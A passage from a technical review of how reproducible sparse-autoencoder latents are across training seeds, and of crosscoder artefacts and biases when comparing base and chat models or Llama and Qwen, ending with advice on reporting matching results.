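| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct activations at several levels of sparsity. The L1 design is by far the most stable but explains the least variance. Longer training does not make TopK fully stable, since about 8 per cent of its latents still hardly ever reappeared after 10 billion tokens.

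Stable latents are not necessarily the network's features, because every run could make the same mistake. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, tested recovery on artificial data with 16 known features in eight dimensions. TopK latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true features, compared with 0.63 for a standard autoencoder. The test was very small and idealised, but it is a reason not to choose L1 for its stability alone.

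Song and colleagues are more optimistic about real networks than Paulo and Belrose. They report an average matched similarity of about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language-model activations. However, an average similarity does not determine the share of latents that are reproduced. The average would be about 0.80 if every latent had a similarity of 0.80, or if 70 per cent had a similarity of 0.97 and the rest 0.40. At a threshold of 0.7, the reproduced share would be 100 per cent in the first case and 70 per cent in the second. At 0.9, it would be zero in the first case and still 70 per cent in the second.

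The share of latents reproduced across seeds can also rise because the dictionary shrinks. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to TopK autoencoders for a small Pythia model. Among latents that survived training, the share reproduced across three seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But in the setting for which they give counts, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents survived. The number of reproduced latents therefore grew much less than the share did, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would learn similar latents, but they did not train one.

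### Frequency and its exception

Frequent latents tend to reappear across runs, which fits the artificial experiments, where dictionaries recovered mostly frequent features. In GPT-2, the difference in frequency is modest. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs had an average density of 0.44 per cent, compared with 0.18 per cent for those that reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

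The least reproducible latents were also narrower in content. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their descriptions and "phrase" in 4 per cent, compared with 11 and 32 per cent for the most reproducible latents. Many of the specialised latents in a single dictionary may therefore be word-fragment detectors that would not appear in another run.

Many frequent latents, however, have no match in other runs. EleutherAI suspects that splitting and absorption are the cause, with each run dividing general features differently. These latents could also be arbitrary axes of a subspace that is stable across runs, as many dense latents seem to be. The EleutherAI post also reports that the latents with the lowest interpretability scores fire most often and tend to have low similarity between runs, as one would expect of arbitrary axes. It is therefore worth comparing the subspaces spanned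 by each run's dense latents before dismissing a frequent latent that has no match.

### An artefact or a real feature

An unmatched latent could be an artefact, meaning a direction that one run learned by chance and that has no special role in the network. It could also be a real feature, because if the network has more features than the dictionary has latents, each run may learn a different sample of the less important ones.

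One unmatched latent in Pythia looks like a feature that the second run missed. It fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description identifies the passages where it fires with 86.5 per cent accuracy. Its closest partner in the other run has a similarity of 0.10 and responds to characters inside longer words. However, latents trained on random networks can also have convincing descriptions, so a convincing description is not enough to show that the second run missed a real feature.

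More runs make it easier to distinguish real features from artefacts. Suppose each run keeps a random tenth of a large pool of real features. With nine runs, a real feature found in one would be absent from the other eight 43 per cent of the time, so nine runs are too few to distinguish it from an artefact. With 96 runs, it would be absent from the other 95 only about once in 22,000 cases, while a chance direction in a space of several hundred dimensions should almost never recur.

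For a single latent, a more direct test uses the tokens on which it fires:

1. Encode those tokens with the other run's autoencoder, and measure how much of the activation's component along the latent's decoder direction is missing from the reconstruction.
2. Repeat the measurement for random mixtures of the unmatched latents' directions, because every autoencoder misses part of every direction.
3. If unusually much is missing, remove the component from the network's activation and check whether the predictions change more than they do for the random mixtures.

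If the second run is missing much of the latent's information and this affects the model's predictions, that suggests the second run missed a real feature. If little is missing, the second run represents the same information with other latents, and the unmatched latent is only one way of dividing it. Another way to check for missing information is to stitch the latent into the other dictionary, as Leask and colleagues did across dictionary sizes.

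Gerasimov and colleagues studied the unmatched latents as a group and found evidence that they cover a real region of activation space, though their individual directions within it are arbitrary. They first compared the effects of removing rarely and widely reproduced latents from the reconstruction. Because rarely reproduced latents fire less often, the team removed four of them for every widely reproduced one. Judging by average firing rates, removing the rarely reproduced latents eliminated about 1.6 times as many firings as removing the widely reproduced ones, but did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The rarely reproduced latents also tend to fire more weakly, which probably explains part of the difference.

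They then compared the directions that these latents span. The main directions from one run described the rarely reproduced latents of another run nearly as well as that run's own directions did. Some of this overlap is expected by chance, because the latents spread over the equivalent of about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture the same share of any direction's squared length on average. The overlap is therefore more informative when the comparison uses only the first few directions.

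An artificial example shows that the proposed mechanism can produce unmatched latents. In it, 80 features had their own directions and 20 were confined to a plane. Autoencoders trained from different seeds nearly always recovered the first group, but latents for the second reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unmatched latent in a real model arises this way.

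Reproducibility across seeds also distinguished a trained network from a random one, which interpretability scores had failed to do. When the same autoencoders were trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2, far fewer latents recurred across many seeds, although the latents could still score highly on automatic interpretation. Agreement between seeds is therefore useful evidence that a dictionary reflects something the network learned, but it can't establish that each latent is a feature.

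### Latents that seem to belong to one model

Suppose an analyst trains one autoencoder on each of two networks and looks for latents without a counterpart. On the Pythia figures, 58 per cent would lack one even if the networks were identical. A crosscoder reduces this problem by training a single dictionary on the activations of both networks. Each latent has one activation $f_j(x)$ and two decoder directions. For a base model and a version trained to chat, the reconstructions are

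$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

The decoder directions don't have to have length 1, so their lengths show how much each model uses a latent. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the relative difference

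$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

They call a latent chat-only if this value is above 0.9, meaning its base direction is less than a fifth as long as its chat direction. A latent is base-only if the value is below 0.1, and common to both models if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. They show that two artefacts can make a latent look chat-only even though the base model represents the same thing.

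The L1 penalty causes complete shrinkage. In a crosscoder, this penalty is proportional to $f_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and the penalty weight is 0.4. The loss is lowest when each strength is reduced by 0.2, so the crosscoder learns 0.8 for the chat model and zero for the base model. The latent then looks chat-only, and the base model's share of the feature becomes part of the reconstruction error.

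**Latent decoupling** occurs when other latents represent a chat-only latent's feature in the base model. If a feature has strength 1 in both models, one common latent incurs an L1 penalty of 2. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire on the same tokens also incur 2 in total, so the penalty doesn't favour the common latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose directions had a cosine of 1. BatchTopK discourages such pairs because a pair uses two of the limited number of active latents instead of one.

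To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues measure how much of a supposedly chat-only latent is present in each model's activations. They find the multiple of $f_j d_j^{\text{chat}}$ that best fits the base activations and divide it by the multiple that best fits the chat activations. In the shrinkage example, the multiples are 0.25 and 1.25, and their ratio of 0.2 recovers the feature's true relative strength. They detect shrinkage by repeating the calculation on the reconstruction errors, and decoupling by repeating it on the reconstructions.

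Minder and colleagues trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, both with an L0 of 100. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed at least one of the two checks. The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer chat-only latents, so they took the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta_j$. At every cut-off they tried, more of these passed both checks than of the L1 latents, even though the selection included latents with less extreme $\Delta_j$ values.

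A causal test supported this result. Minder and colleagues added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activation, ran the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's. For the first nine tokens examined in each answer, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta_j$ closed 50 per cent of the gap, and the other half closed 6 per cent. Under L1, the latents with the highest $\Delta_j$ did no better than the rest. Ranking the L1 latents by the fitted ratios did identify the influential ones, so the L1 dictionary contained useful latents that $\Delta_j$ failed to pick out.

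Even a latent that passes every check may not be new. A crosscoder has only one activation per latent, so it can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an existing feature that now fires on different inputs.

### The bias towards common latents

BatchTopK makes the label "chat-only" more reliable, but the crosscoder may still miss features that only one model has. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, argue that the joint loss favours latents useful to both models. If a feature has strength 1 in both models, a shared latent removes an error of 1 from each model's reconstruction each time it fires. A latent for a feature that only one model has removes half as much error in total, so the feature must occur about twice as often to reduce the loss by the same amount.

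In artificial data, crosscoders learned exclusive features later in training than common ones. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model with a different architecture, even the standard crosscoder latents most biased towards one model had a decoder direction in the other. The average values imply that this other direction was about an eighth as long for the 500 latents most biased towards Llama, and about a fifth as long for the 500 most biased towards Qwen.

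Their remedy, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, divides the dictionary into three parts before training. One part can reconstruct only the first model's activations, another only the second's, and the third both. On artificial data with 2,048 features, this method recovered more of the 102 features exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the features. It also usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than investigating a spurious one.

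The dedicated crosscoder trained on the real models had 5 per cent of its dictionary reserved for exclusive latents. Because the analyst chooses the number of exclusive latents, that number can't show how much two models differ. A dedicated crosscoder would have exclusive latents even if both models were the same. Training one on two copies of a single model would show what these latents look like when there is no difference between the models.

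Jiralerspong and Bricken found some differences that affected behaviour. One Qwen latent controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and steering with it changed Qwen's answers but hardly affected Llama's. This implies that Llama has no directly corresponding direction, though it may still have the concept. Most exclusive latents, however, did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

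The broad latents were also easier to reproduce than the narrow ones. The Communist Party latent appeared in all five runs, which seem to be three with different seeds and two with smaller exclusive shares. A Llama latent for American exceptionalism appeared in four, and latents for narrower topics, such as Hong Kong's political status, appeared in two or three. This is weak evidence that broad latents are generally easier to reproduce, because there were few runs and the examples were hand-picked, but one run is clearly not enough to compile a list of specialised differences.

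### What to report

A single reproduced share is hard to interpret because it depends on the matching rule and on how many rare latents the dictionary contains. In an invented dictionary of 16,000 latents, a more useful report would look like this:

| Density | Latents | Matched at 0.7 | Matched at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1 | 100 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | 5,900 | 75% | 60% |
| Below 0.001 | 10,000 | 20% | 12% |

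The overall share at 0.7 is 40 per cent, which on its own would not show that agreement is good in the middle band and poor among rare latents. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physical equations, follows part of this practice by reporting the shares above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for each pair of its three seeds.

The report should also state whether the matching used encoder directions, decoder directions or both, whether it ignored the sign, and whether it included dead latents. The number of seeds matters because a latent with no match in two other runs may still reappear in a third. What changed between runs also matters. Both large seed studies kept the order of the training data fixed, so their figures don't include variation from data order. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the autoencoders in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so agreement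 between them may partly reflect that shared seed.

The analyst should count links between parent and child latents separately from the latents themselves. If each latent independently has a 42 per cent chance of reappearing, both latents in a pair will reappear in only about 18 per cent of cases. The analyst should report how many linked pairs had both latents in the second run, and how many of those pairs were still linked.
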